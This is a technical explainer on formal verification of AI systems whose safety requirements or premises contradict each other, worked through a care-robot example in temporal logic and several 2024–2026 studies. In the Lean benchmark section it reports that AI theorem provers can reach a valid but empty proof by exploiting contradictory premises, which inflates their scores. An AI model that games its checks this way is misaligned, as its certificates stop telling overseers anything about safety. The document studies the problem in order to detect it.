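# Verification guarantees when the safety specification is inconsistent

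## What a verifier claims and how a specification can be inconsistent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Chip makers and aviation engineers have relied on it for decades, and some AI researchers now want to extend it to AI systems that act with little supervision. Such a proof always starts from assumptions. Several people with different jobs and concerns often write these assumptions and the requirements, and what they write can be contradictory. The proof may then establish much less than its readers suppose, or no system may be able to pass.

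### The claim

A verifier is a program that checks an AI system against its specification. If the check succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is evidence that lets others check the verdict independently. The verifier's claim always has the form "under these premises, this policy meets these requirements."

The policy, also called a strategy or controller, is the rule by which the AI system chooses its outputs from what it has observed. The environment is everything the system does not control, and a verifier may treat it as an adversary or as a chance process. The premises are everything the proof assumes. They consist of a world model, any further assumptions about the environment, and any axioms. The world model describes mathematically how the environment behaves and how the system's outputs affect it. A requirement is a condition that the system's behaviour must meet, and the specification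 is the set of all requirements. A trace is a complete step-by-step history of inputs and outputs. The verifier claims that every requirement holds on every trace the policy can produce in an environment that satisfies the premises.

The claim does not cover traces that the premises exclude. If the premises rule out power cuts and a robot drops a tray during one, the proof is still correct even though the tray fell. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online essay defending the approach, addresses Andrew Dickson's version of this complaint, that such proofs concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The essay grants the point but replies that an inexact model can still be true. For example, a model that only puts an upper limit of 50 on some temperature is accurate as long as the real temperature stays below 50, and a proof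 can safely rely on it. A model that allows everything the real environment can do, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation.

Guarantees also differ in strength. The essay distinguishes a yes-or-no proof ("subsystems A and B never run at the same time") from a proven bound on a probability ("the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent") and from a proof that an estimate will converge on the right answer given enough computation. All three depend on their premises, and sometimes we can calculate how much. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this probability is at least about 37 per cent.

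### Guaranteed-safe AI

The most complete programme for applying such proofs to advanced AI is called guaranteed-safe AI, after a 2024 position paper. The term refers to AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce.

In the formal definition, a policy π maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It uses a set because the modellers may have no good grounds for choosing a single distribution for some matters, above all human behaviour. The safety specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

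The definition does not require that any policy be able to reach the permissible range. The paper's discussion of specifications concentrates on other problems: "harm" is vague, measurable proxies for it fail once a system optimises for them, and data about human preferences rarely single out one reward function. The paper allows for several specifications at once, with risk criteria ideally set through collective deliberation. One of its examples gives a self-driving car a "rulebook", a set of rules with a (possibly partial) ranking among them. A ranking helps someone who already knows that two rules conflict, but the definition includes no step at which the verifier would discover the conflict.

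If ψ(π, m) is the probability that all the requirements hold, and the requirements contradict each other outright, then ψ is 0 for every policy and a correct verifier issues no certificate. But a bad policy can also fail to get a certificate when the requirements are consistent, so the developers can't tell from the result alone whether the problem is the policy or the requirements. They may spend a long time improving a policy when no policy could be certified.

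Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out to put this design into practice. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme has moved £18m from machine learning into proof tools and chosen cybersecurity as its first application, and it is due to end in late 2027.

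### The temporal operators and the care robot

Requirements on behaviour over time are usually written in linear temporal logic, which treats a trace as an infinite sequence of steps and adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic.

- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ is true at this step and every later one.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ is true at this step or at some later one.
- GF φ ("again and again φ") holds if, from every step, φ is still to come. On an endless trace this means that φ is true infinitely often.

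The remaining symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". An if-then statement counts as true whenever its if-part is false.

A violation of G ¬r occurs at the first step where r is true. No finite record can establish a violation of GF ¬r, because r might still become false later. Specialists in formal methods call conditions like G ¬r safety properties and conditions like GF ¬r liveness properties. The "safety specification" of guaranteed-safe AI is broader and may contain both.

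The next example is a robot that looks after one patient in a care home. At each step it receives two inputs. The input c is true when an emergency call comes from the patient's room, and p is true when the privacy light outside the room is on. After seeing both, the robot chooses two outputs for the same step: r, to be in the room, and l, to log the visit. A step is long enough for the robot to reach the room. Four people have each contributed a rule.

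| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1, privacy | G(p → ¬r) | While the privacy light is on, the robot stays out. |
| R2, clinical | G(c → r) | Whenever a call comes, the robot is in the room. |
| R3, charging | GF ¬r | The robot leaves the room again and again, so that it can charge. |
| R4, audit | G(r → l) | Whenever the robot is in the room, it logs the visit. |

Two more rules are for comparison and are not part of the robot's specification. R5, "always present", is G r, and R6, "never enter", is G ¬r.

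R1 to R4 look reasonable together, and many traces satisfy all of them. For example, suppose three steps repeat forever. In the first, all is quiet and the robot is outside. In the second, a call comes with the light off, and the robot answers and logs it. In the third, the light is on, there is no call, and the robot is outside again. The robot answers every call, respects the light, has two of every three steps for charging, and keeps a complete log.

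### Degrees of inconsistency

A specification is unsatisfiable when no trace satisfies it, whatever the system and the environment do. {R5, R6} is the simplest case, because the robot would have to be both inside and outside the room at the first step. {R3, R5} is also unsatisfiable, because R5 requires the robot to always be in the room and R3 requires it to be outside again and again. This contradiction appears only over the whole infinite trace. A robot that has stayed in the room for a thousand steps has kept R5 and has not yet broken R3.

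The pair {R2, R6} can be satisfied, but only on traces with no emergency call. As soon as a patient calls, R2 requires the robot to be in the room and R6 requires it to stay out. A tool that only looks for one satisfying trace will still report success, even though the clinical rule is never triggered on the trace it finds. A requirement that holds in this way, although some part of it plays no role, is called a vacuous pass. The same problem arises whenever every rule has the form "when this happens, do that", because a trace with no triggering events satisfies all the rules even if their prescribed responses conflict.

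The conflict in {R1, R2} is harder to see because the robot can follow both rules as long as no call comes while the light is on. But the robot controls neither the calls nor the light. If a call does come while the light is on, R2 requires r and R1 requires ¬r at the same step, so every policy breaks at least one rule. Such a specification is unrealizable, meaning that no policy satisfies it against every behaviour the environment may show, even if some traces satisfy it. An unsatisfiable specification has no satisfying trace, even if the inputs are chosen to help the robot.

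- Satisfiable: there are inputs and there are outputs such that the requirements hold.
- Realizable: there is a policy such that, for all inputs, the requirements hold.

A specification is satisfiable if the policy can meet it for at least one sequence of inputs, and realizable if the policy can meet it whatever the inputs are. A verifier can decide realizability by treating it as a game between the policy and the environment. Every unsatisfiable specification is also unrealizable. Theset {R2, R6} is unrealizable too, because a single call is enough to force a violation.

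{R2, R3} is also unrealizable, though the conflict takes longer to appear. If the call button jams and c stays true forever, R2 requires the robot to stay in the room forever, so it never charges. R4 causes no such problem, because the robot controls the log and can write in it whenever it enters the room. The robot's actual specification, R1 to R4, is therefore satisfiable but unrealizable. Fixing the conflict between privacy and clinical care would not make it realizable, because the conflict between clinical care and charging would remain.

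Whether a policy can comply also depends on the premises. Suppose the care home wires the light so that any call switches it off. Then G ¬(c ∧ p) becomes a reasonable assumption about the environment, and the policy "be in the room exactly when there is a call" always meets R1 and R2, though the guarantee now depends on the wiring. This creates a problem for sound overapproximation, which deliberately allows more than will really happen. A careful modeller who is unsure of the wiring will let call and light coincide, which makes the pair of rules unrealizable even though they might have worked in the building.

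Modelling the environment as a random process replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. If the call and the light coincide with probability one in ten thousand at each step, independently of the past, then no policy can keep both rules over a thousand steps with a probability above roughly 90 per cent. Over an endless trace the probability is zero. A certificate for a limited period may therefore be available where one for all time is not, if 90 per cent is acceptable for an emergency call.

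Researchers who work with real rule sets draw a similar distinction. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) studies rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", which ethicists, lawyers and other non-engineers write for assistive robots and similar systems. The paper uses the term "vacuous conflict" when triggering a rule always leads to a clash with other rules, as R2 does with R6. (This is different from a vacuous pass.) A "situational conflict" arises only after certain histories, as with R2 and R1. Delays can make such histories hard to foresee. In one of the paper's examples, one rule requires C within five hours of event B, and another forbids C for ten hours after event A. If A happens at hour 1 and B at hour 2, then C is due by hour 7 but forbidden until hour 11, so a breach is already certain at hour 2, even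 though no rule has been broken yet.

### Contradictory premises

All the cases so far are conflicts among requirements. The premises can also contradict each other, which affects the certificate differently.

Suppose the electrician supplies the assumption that call and light never coincide, G ¬(c ∧ p). The ward manager, describing how staff behave, adds that somebody always switches the light on when a patient calls, G(c → p). The statistician adds that at least one call will come, F c. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because when the call comes the light goes on with it, which violates the electrician's assumption. Since no trace satisfies the premises, the claim "on every trace that the premises allow, the requirements hold" is vacuously true, and a verifier can prove it for any policy and any requirement, including R5 and R6. A sound overapproximation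 is cautious because it allows more traces than can occur, whereas contradictory premises allow none and make the proof easier.

Inconsistency becomes more likely as more teams contribute to the premises. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that perception models, planning components, simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different view of uncertainty, acceptable risk or the conditions in which the system may operate. She also notes that operational assumptions and safety constraints are often left out of the learned world model. Someone then has to add them by hand, and nothing ensures that the additions agree with the model or with one another.

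### Why several authors produce such rules

Each of the rules R1 to R4 makes sense in its author's own field. The privacy officer was thinking of a patient getting dressed, and the clinician of a patient on the floor. Feng and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to stakeholders' different and potentially conflicting jargon, goals, priorities and responsibilities. Some conflicts disappear if a rule's author thinks of the exception in time. For example, Feng and colleagues quote a rule that tells a robot to open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. R1 has no exception for emergencies, and the person most likely to think of one did not write the rule.

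Other conflicts stay hidden because the formulas leave out common knowledge. In another of their examples, one rule tells the system to mute notifications when the battery is low, and a second tells it to send the user a warning. A person would see the conflict, but a checker that treats "mute notifications" and "send a warning" as unrelated symbols finds the rules compatible. The care robot's rules would have the same problem if the clinician had written "attend the patient" as a separate output instead of using r. The checker would then let the robot attend the patient from the corridor, and R1 and R2 would pass. Feng and colleagues had a language model suggest such relations between terms, removed logically inconsistent suggestions with a filtering algorithm, and then asked the stakeholders to review the rest. They used the filter because language models also suggest relations that do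 not exist, and a false one could create a conflict that is not in the stakeholders' rules.

Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to understand and audit. The open problems she lists for her programme include how groups of stakeholders should deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and how to combine their preferences when these are only partly known.

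## Checking whether the premises contradict each other

When the premises of a proof contradict each other, every policy passes, whereas contradictory requirements make nearly every policy fail. Developers investigate failures but have no reason to investigate a pass, so they should check the premises for contradictions first.

### Why anything follows from a contradiction

Suppose the care robot's premises include F c (a call will come at some step), which the statistician supplied, and G ¬c (no call ever comes), left over from an engineer's model of an unoccupied room. The policy under test keeps the robot in the room forever. In a real care home this policy breaks R1, the privacy rule, the first time somebody switches the privacy light on. Yet the premises give a valid proof that it meets R1:

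1. By F c, a call comes at some step. Call it step k.
2. Therefore "a call comes at step k, or the robot meets R1" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
3. By G ¬c, no call comes at step k.
4. The first part of the "or" statement is false, so the second part must be true: the robot meets R1.

The proof uses no fact about the robot, and any other statement could replace "the robot meets R1". If we replace it with "the robot breaks R1", the same four steps prove the opposite. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

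Contradictory requirements have a different effect from contradictory premises. Let T be the traces the policy can produce, A the traces that satisfy the premises, and S the traces that satisfy the requirements. The claim being verified is that every trace in both T and A is also in S, or T ∩ A ⊆ S. If the premises contradict each other, A is empty and the claim is vacuously true. If the requirements contradict each other, S is empty and a single trace in T ∩ A makes the claim false. Every policy that has at least one trace under the premises therefore fails a specification that contains both R5 and R6. The same situation arises in theorem proving. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the goal a < a, with no assumptions, as an example of an unprovable goal. If the premises and the requirements are both contradictory,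 the policy passes and the contradiction in the requirements stays hidden.

T ∩ A can also be empty when A is not. Suppose the battery supplier adds the charging rule, R3, as a premise. Many traces satisfy R3, but the policy that keeps the robot in the room forever produces none of them. No trace is left to check, so the policy passes R1 and every other requirement. Whenever a premise mentions the robot's outputs, the tests below have to cover the premises together with the policy.

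Quantitative guarantees have the same weakness. Suppose a verifier for guaranteed-safe AI takes ψ(π, m) to be the lowest probability of success over all behaviours the world model allows. If the model allows none, the usual convention for numbers between 0 and 1 sets this lowest value to 1, a perfect score. Simulation is safer in this respect, because a program that generates random traces and discards those that violate the premises would discard every trace if the premises contradicted each other, and somebody would probably notice.

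### How conflicting requirements end up among the premises

Few people would write F c next to G ¬c. Contradictory premises more often begin as conflicting requirements that someone later assumes are met.

Contradictory premises can arise when teams divide the work. Suppose one team builds the robot's navigation and another builds its log. The logging team has to prove R4, that the robot logs every visit, and it assumes that the navigation software meets its own requirements, R1 and R2. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and large systems are hard to verify without it. But R1 and R2 together imply that a call never comes while the privacy light is on. If someone has also added the premise F(c ∧ p), based on the care home's records, that a call will come at some point while the light is on, the logging team's premises contradict each other. A log that never records anything then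 passes R4. The navigation team, which has to prove R1 and R2 instead of assuming them, finds that no policy passes.

Without F(c ∧ p), the logging team's premises are consistent, but its proof still covers only traces on which a call and the light never coincide. Checking the premises for contradictions will not reveal this limit.

A modeller can cause the same problem by building rules into the world model as constraints. Encoding R1 this way deletes every step on which the robot is in the room with the light on, and encoding R2 deletes every step on which a call comes and the robot is outside. When a call comes with the light on, both options are gone and the model has no next step. A verifier that checks only infinite traces then leaves out every history that leads to this point. If a call is certain to come with the light on eventually, no traces remain. If this is possible but not certain,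 the verifier drops the histories in which the rules conflict and passes the policy based on the others. Searching for deadlocks, which are reachable states with no next step, can catch both cases.

### Looking for a trace that satisfies the premises

The most direct test is to use a solver to search for one trace that satisfies all the premises. The solver will report that none exists for F c and G ¬c. If it finds a trace, the premises are consistent, and the people who wrote them can read the trace and judge whether it resembles their care home.

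The solver must check all the premises together. Any two of the previous section's three statements from the electrician, the ward manager and the statistician are consistent, so comparing premises in pairs would find nothing wrong. The solver must also consider infinite traces, because the contradiction between R3 and R5 appears only on those, and a tool that examines only the first thousand steps would miss it. Solvers for linear temporal logic do this by looking for a trace with a finite stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever. If any trace satisfies the premises, some trace of this form does.

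A single trace that satisfies the premises shows little beyond their consistency. Nothing may happen on that trace, so the requirements pass vacuously, a problem covered in its own section below. The trace also doesn't show that the premises are true. For policies, it is better to check whether the policy can produce a trace that satisfies the premises. This check catches the robot that never leaves to charge.

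### Trying to prove False

A solver can also try to derive False, a statement that is never true, from the premises alone. This adds nothing for premises in linear temporal logic, because a single procedure either finds a trace that satisfies them or establishes that none exists. Premises about programs, real numbers or unbounded data often need richer logics, for which no procedure can decide consistency in every case. In those logics, the search for an example that satisfies the premises and the search for a contradiction are separate, and both may fail.

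The largest published use of this test comes from mathematics. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks each proof. Developers evaluate AI theorem provers on collections of problems stated in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 released versions of five such collections, about 10,000 problems in all. One of its automatic checkers tries to derive False from a theorem's premises with two standard Lean tools, omega for linear arithmetic on whole numbers and simp for simplification. For example, it catches a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0 for an integer x.

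The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about arithmetic, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero, and many may be harmless. For 398 findings, a machine-checkable certificate shows that the problem is defective. These include 199 unproved axioms and 79 theorems with counterexamples, but the published figures give no separate count of theorems with contradictory premises. Subtracting the axioms and counterexamples leaves 120 findings that may involve contradictory premises, of which 86 are in the full version of FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems. This is only a rough guide, because one theorem can trigger several checkers, the breakdown omits some small categories, and several of the 13 versions share problems. If most of the 86 have contradictory premises, the rate in FormalMath is about 1.5 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because omega and simp find only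 shallow contradictions.

The 199 axioms are all in a collection called ProverBench. An axiom is a premise that a prover can cite freely and that doesn't have to appear in the theorem's statement. A test that covers only the listed premises will therefore miss a contradiction that an axiom introduces. Lean can print the axioms a finished proof depends on, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checking that list. They also warn about a Lean feature that accepts the result of a compiled computation without having the kernel repeat it. Compiler bugs have already made it possible to prove False using this feature, even though nobody had written a false premise.

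In one of the audit's examples, a small slip made the premises contradictory. An earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, included a problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad about an endless word W in the letters a and b. W repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. To express "minimal", the Lean version assumed that W doesn't repeat with any period N′ smaller than N. Since N is at least 3, this includes N′ = 0, where the premise is false because shifting a word by no letters leaves it unchanged, so every word repeats with period 0. A model-generated proof derived both "W has period 0" and "W does not have period 0", concluded False, and from that obtained the theorem without any combinatorics. The proof is valid, so the kernel correctly accepted it. The maintainers have since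 corrected the statement, and requiring N′ to be greater than 0 is enough to repair it.

An automated prover that searches for any proof the kernel accepts may well take this route when it is shorter than the intended one. Ammann expects AI systems to take over the search for proofs, which would make this more of a concern.

By the logic of T ∩ A ⊆ S, contradictory premises can raise a prover's score, while a defect that makes a theorem unprovable can only lower it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 problems with certified defects that made the statements unprovable. Neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. These results agree with the logic, though the sample is small.

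The audit also tested whether language models could find errors by comparing a problem with its Lean version. They did poorly on the category that includes contradictory premises. On a scale where 1 means that a model finds every error and raises no false alarms, the two main models scored 0.18 and 0.15 on this category, against about 0.5 for missing or wrong conditions. The category also covers other errors, so these scores only roughly indicate how well the models detect contradictions. One problem in the category assumes positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and uses the common convention that aₙ₊₁ is another name for a₁. Its Lean version assumes that all n + 1 numbers are strictly increasing and that the last equals the first. Each assumption looks like a fair rendering of part of the problem, but they can't both be true.

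### Replacing the goal

When a proof already exists, the verifier can test the premises without searching for a contradiction by replacing the statement to be proved with a new symbol Q, about which nothing is known, and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the same proof would work for any statement, including False, so the premises must be contradictory. The four-step proof about the care robot fails this test because it still works when "Q" replaces "the robot meets R1" in every line. A proof of R1 that doesn't depend on a contradiction has to use what R1 means, so it would no longer work after the replacement.

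Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use this test on Lean versions of formulas from NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF). Formula 7.13.5 approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) whose real and imaginary parts are both positive. The library lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contains all of these zeros and that their real parts strictly increase along it.

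The two assumptions contradict each other. The imaginary parts of the zeros approach 0 along the sequence. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of any of these zeros gives another zero, so the function has zeros with arbitrarily small real parts, including some smaller than the first entry's. The sequence is complete, so it must contain these zeros, but it can't, because every later entry has a larger real part than the first.

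The proof compiled, and every method that Mei and Douglas compared accepted the translation except their vacuity check, which includes the opaque-goal test. The methods that accepted it included a language model that compared the formula with the Lean code, and a procedure in which one model translated the code back into English and another compared the result with the source. A quick attempt to derive False would probably also have missed the contradiction, because it depends on facts about the zeros of a special function that general-purpose tools are unlikely to supply. However, Mei and Douglas built the check because of this case, after a review of the proof had exposed the problem. The result is good evidence that the test can detect a deep contradiction, but it gives little indication of how often the test will find new ones.

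Software verifiers can apply the same idea without editing the proof. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can warn when it has proved an assertion from contradictory assumptions. To prove an assertion, the verifier uses a solver to refute the combination "the assumptions hold and the assertion fails". If the refutation never uses "the assertion fails", the assumptions contradict each other.

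The opaque-goal test has several blind spots:

- It needs a finished proof. Mei and Douglas could not apply it to two of their comparison datasets, which contain statements without proofs.
- It can miss a proof that begins by taking the goal apart. Suppose the goal is "R1 and R4", and the proof splits it in two and derives each half from the contradiction. Q has no halves, so the altered proof stops working and the test raises no alarm. Testing each half separately solves this.
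- It reports nothing if the premises are contradictory but the proof happens to use only a consistent part of them. That may be the right result, since such a proof can still support a guarantee, as a later section explains.

### Correct answers from contradictory premises

A correct conclusion is not evidence that the premises were consistent. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) studied a system that reads premises in English and decides whether a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain. A language model first gives an answer and lists its reasoning steps, and a theorem prover checks each step separately. If the model's answer is "uncertain", the system translates the premises and the approved steps into logic, and the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, then its negation. The system changes the answer to "true" if the hypothesis is proved, or "false" if its negation is.

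Across four benchmarks and five language models, the prover changed 378 labels, and 52 of the new labels were wrong. A check with another solver, Z3, found that the translated premises were unsatisfiable in 41 of the 52 wrong cases. All 41 had been changed to "true" because the prover tries the hypothesis before its negation. Another 28 new labels rested on unsatisfiable premises but were correct because the right answer happened to be "true". Altogether, 69 of the 378 proofs, or 18 per cent, would have succeeded for any hypothesis.

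In 56 of these 69 cases the translated premises were contradictory from the start, and in 17 of those 56, the phrase "either … or" was part of the cause. The benchmark's puzzles use the phrase to mean one or the other but not both, while the translation allowed both. In one puzzle, everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. Other premises imply that a woman called Michelle thinks outside the box, and another states that she can't express herself. In the translation, thinking outside the box is enough to imply that she can express herself, so the premises contradict each other, and the system concluded that Michelle is creative. With the intended reading there is no contradiction. Michelle must then also bring joy to adults, and the remaining premises imply that she is not creative. Stakeholders who write premises for a robot also use "or" without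 making clear which meaning they intend.

The other 13 contradictions came from steps that the prover had already approved and the system then reused as premises. The logging team had the same problem on a larger scale. A step that really follows from consistent premises can't make them contradictory, so the fault must lie in the translation or in an unproved earlier step that the approved step relied on. Some of the steps were not claims about the puzzle. For instance, the sentence "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice" became a formula that is false in every situation. Because an approved step can still make the premises contradictory, the test for contradictions has to run again whenever a premise is added.

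The obvious remedy is to refuse a verdict when the premises are unsatisfiable. On ProverQA, the benchmark with nearly all of these cases, Canoğlu and Qara calculate that this would raise the share of correct relabellings from 78.4 to 96.4 per cent. It would also lower the system's overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, because 27 of the refused answers had been right by luck. A developer who cares only about the benchmark score might leave the check out. For a verifier, the lost accuracy doesn't matter, because a certificate that would also have been issued for an unsafe policy is no evidence of safety, even if the policy happens to be safe.

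Provers work under a time limit, and Canoğlu and Qara count a time-out as "no proof". This is cautious when the prover is trying to confirm a reasoning step, because the system then leaves the step out. But when the prover is searching for a contradiction, a time-out makes the premises appear consistent even though a longer search might have proved False. The opaque-goal test has the same problem if the altered proof takes too long to check. The search for a satisfying trace is safer, because it succeeds only if it finds one. If neither a trace nor a contradiction is found within the time limit, it remains unknown whether the premises are consistent, and therefore whether a proof that needs all of them guarantees anything.

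## Checking whether the requirements can all hold at once

If the premises are consistent, the next test is whether the requirements contradict each other. This test needs no policy, so the people who write the requirements can run it before anyone builds the robot.

### Searching for one trace

The basic test looks for a trace that satisfies every requirement. *LTL satisfiability checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007) shows that an ordinary model checker can run this test. A model checker takes a model of a system and a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), and either confirms that the formula holds on every trace of the model or returns a trace on which it fails. To test R1 to R4, a developer supplies a universal model, which can produce every possible trace, and uses the model checker to test the claim that the four rules never hold on the same trace. The model checker returns a trace on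 which all four hold. For {R5, R6}, it confirms that the two rules never hold on the same trace, so that pair is unsatisfiable.

LTL formulas concern an endless future, but a model checker works step by step. It therefore adds true-or-false variables that record whether some part of a formula holds from the current step onwards. {R3, R5} needs three:

- g stands for G r. It is true exactly when r is true now and g is true at the next step.
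- f stands for F ¬r. It is true exactly when r is false now or f is true at the next step.
- h stands for GF ¬r. It is true exactly when f is true now and h is true at the next step.

A satisfying trace must start with g and h true. Then g stays true, so r is true at every step and the robot never leaves. But f can stay true as well, because leaving can be postponed at every step. The model checker therefore adds a fairness condition that either f or r must be false at infinitely many steps. Without it, a robot that postpones leaving forever would satisfy the charging rule. No trace meets all these conditions, so {R3, R5} is unsatisfiable.

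Each extra variable can double the number of states to search. R1 to R4 need five extra variables, which together with c, p, r and l makes nine variables and up to 512 states. Twenty more rules with one extra variable each would raise the limit to more than 500 million. As Rozier and Vardi explain in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, LTL satisfiability checking is PSPACE-complete. The memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formulas, but every known method can take exponential time. Verifying a policy against LTL requirements has the same worst-case complexity, so complexity alone is a poor reason to skip the test.

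The choice of tool matters a great deal. Explicit model checkers construct states one by one, while symbolic ones describe large sets of states with compact formulas. Rozier and Vardi tested eleven translation algorithms from nine research tools, dating from 2006, on large formulas, and the symbolic approach was clearly better. They also found that most of the translators for explicit model checkers were research prototypes that often gave wrong results without warning. Such errors are harder to catch when the answer is a bare "unsatisfiable", because the developer has no satisfying trace to check. In a later paper, Rozier and Vardi compared 30 symbolic encodings and found none that was best on every formula, so their program PANDA runs several in parallel and stops when the first one finishes.

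Rozier and Vardi argue that the test should be routine because a successful verification can hide a mistake in the specification. A formula that no trace satisfies is certainly a mistake, and so is one that every trace satisfies. They therefore recommend testing both the specification and its negation. Testing the negation catches requirements that can't fail. For example, if the robot's software made l a copy of r, every policy would meet R4, whatever the real log contained. As with the premises, developers have to test all the requirements together and repeat the test after every change.

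### Adding the world model

Requirements can pass this test on their own and fail it once the world model is included. Suppose we add two premises from earlier to R1 and R2. The ward manager's premise is that somebody switches the light on whenever a patient calls, G(c → p), and the statistician's is that at least one call will come, F c. The two rules can hold together, and so can the two premises. But when the call comes the light is on, so the robot has to break R1 or R2, and no trace satisfies all four formulas. R1 and R2 passed on their own because the test requires only one satisfying trace, which could be one where calls and the light never coincide, and the premises exclude all such traces.

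Adding a formula can only remove traces, so the combined test fails whenever the premises or the requirements fail by themselves. A developer who runs only the combined test won't know what caused the failure, and the repair depends on the cause. A contradiction within the rules will be present in every care home that uses the robot, whereas the conflict above disappears if the staff stop switching on the light.

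The world model also has to supply facts about what the terms mean. In their work with language models, Feng and colleagues use rules for DAISY, a robot that assesses patients in a hospital emergency department. One rule says that when the robot meets a user, it examines the user's state. The rule states no deadline, so the examination has to happen at the same moment as the meeting. If somebody adds the fact that the two events can't coincide, the robot can never meet anyone without breaking the rule. Allowing ten minutes for the examination solves the problem. The conflict is between one rule and one fact, so comparing the rules with each other wouldn't find it.

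Numerical conditions cause similar trouble, because some methods replace each one with an unrelated true-or-false symbol before reasoning about time. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) gives an example in which x starts at 0 and a program repeatedly adds either 1 or a fixed positive number y, yet x must eventually fall to −10,000 or below. This is impossible, but once a symbol replaces "x ≤ −10,000", nothing in the formulas shows that adding positive numbers can't make it true. To detect the contradiction, a tool has to prove a fact that holds at every step, such as x > −10,000.

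### Rules that apply only when something happens

In the published formula, these requirements apply only if, at the start, an input e is positive and x is 0. Any trace on which e starts at 0 makes that condition false and so satisfies the formula, although Heim and Dimitrova call it unsatisfiable. The requirements do contradict each other, but a satisfiability test of the whole formula won't detect it.

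Likewise, {R2, R6} passes a test of the whole set because a trace with no calls satisfies both requirements. Rules of the form "when this happens, do that" therefore need a stricter test.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, test such rules one at a time. Their method, N-Check, works on SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for autonomous systems. The rules use a small vocabulary close to English: "when" introduces the trigger, "then" the response, "within" a time limit and "unless" an exception. N-Check has an exact test for vacuous conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to a clash:

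Rule r is vacuously conflicting if and only if "all the rules hold, and r's trigger occurs at some step" is unsatisfiable.

For R2 in {R2, R6}, the solver searches for a trace that satisfies G(c → r), G ¬r and F c. It finds none, so R2 is vacuously conflicting. R6 has no trigger and applies at every step, so its test is the same as the test of the whole set, which passes. The robot can't obey both rules once a patient calls, but this doesn't mean that R2 is the one to change.

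When two rules both have triggers, the test sometimes flags only one of them. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. Another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. Only the first rule is vacuously conflicting, because a request from an underdressed user triggers the second rule without triggering the first.

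The solver needs to include all the rules in each test. The earlier rules require C within five hours of event B and forbid it for ten hours after event A. If a third rule requires B within five hours of A, then after A the robot can follow any two of the rules but not all three. An earlier tool, SLEECVAL, analyses interactions between only two rules at a time, and people without technical training find its counterexamples hard to interpret, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025).

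Conflicts should be repaired first, because they distort other tests. N-Check also checks for insufficient rule sets, which still permit some behaviour that the stakeholders consider harmful. Suppose this behaviour is "a patient calls and the robot logs nothing". The solver reports that {R2, R6} prevents it, although neither rule mentions the log, because no trace with a call satisfies both rules. A conflict can also make rules appear redundant, so Feng and colleagues resolve conflicts before they look for gaps and redundancies.

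### Conflicts that depend on the situation

{R1, R2} passes the rule-by-rule test because the light can be on with no call, and a call can come with the light off, so each trigger occurs on some trace that satisfies both rules. To find the conflict, the solver has to consider the history up to the moment when a rule applies. A rule is situationally conflicting if some history ends with its trigger and has broken no rule so far, but every continuation breaks one. Both R1 and R2 are situationally conflicting, since the history can be a single step in which a call comes while the light is on and the robot has yet to respond. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, in which every situation that triggers the rule leads to a violation.

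The three tests give different results for the care robot's rules:

| Rules | Can all the rules hold? | Can they hold when each trigger occurs? | Can they still hold after every history without a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {R3, R5} | No | No | No |
| {R2, R6} | Yes | No | No |
| {R1, R2} | Yes | Yes | No |
| {R2, R3} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

{R2, R3} passes all three checks because the calls can always stop, and the robot can then charge. Only a test of whether some policy can comply will detect the problem caused by a jammed call button.

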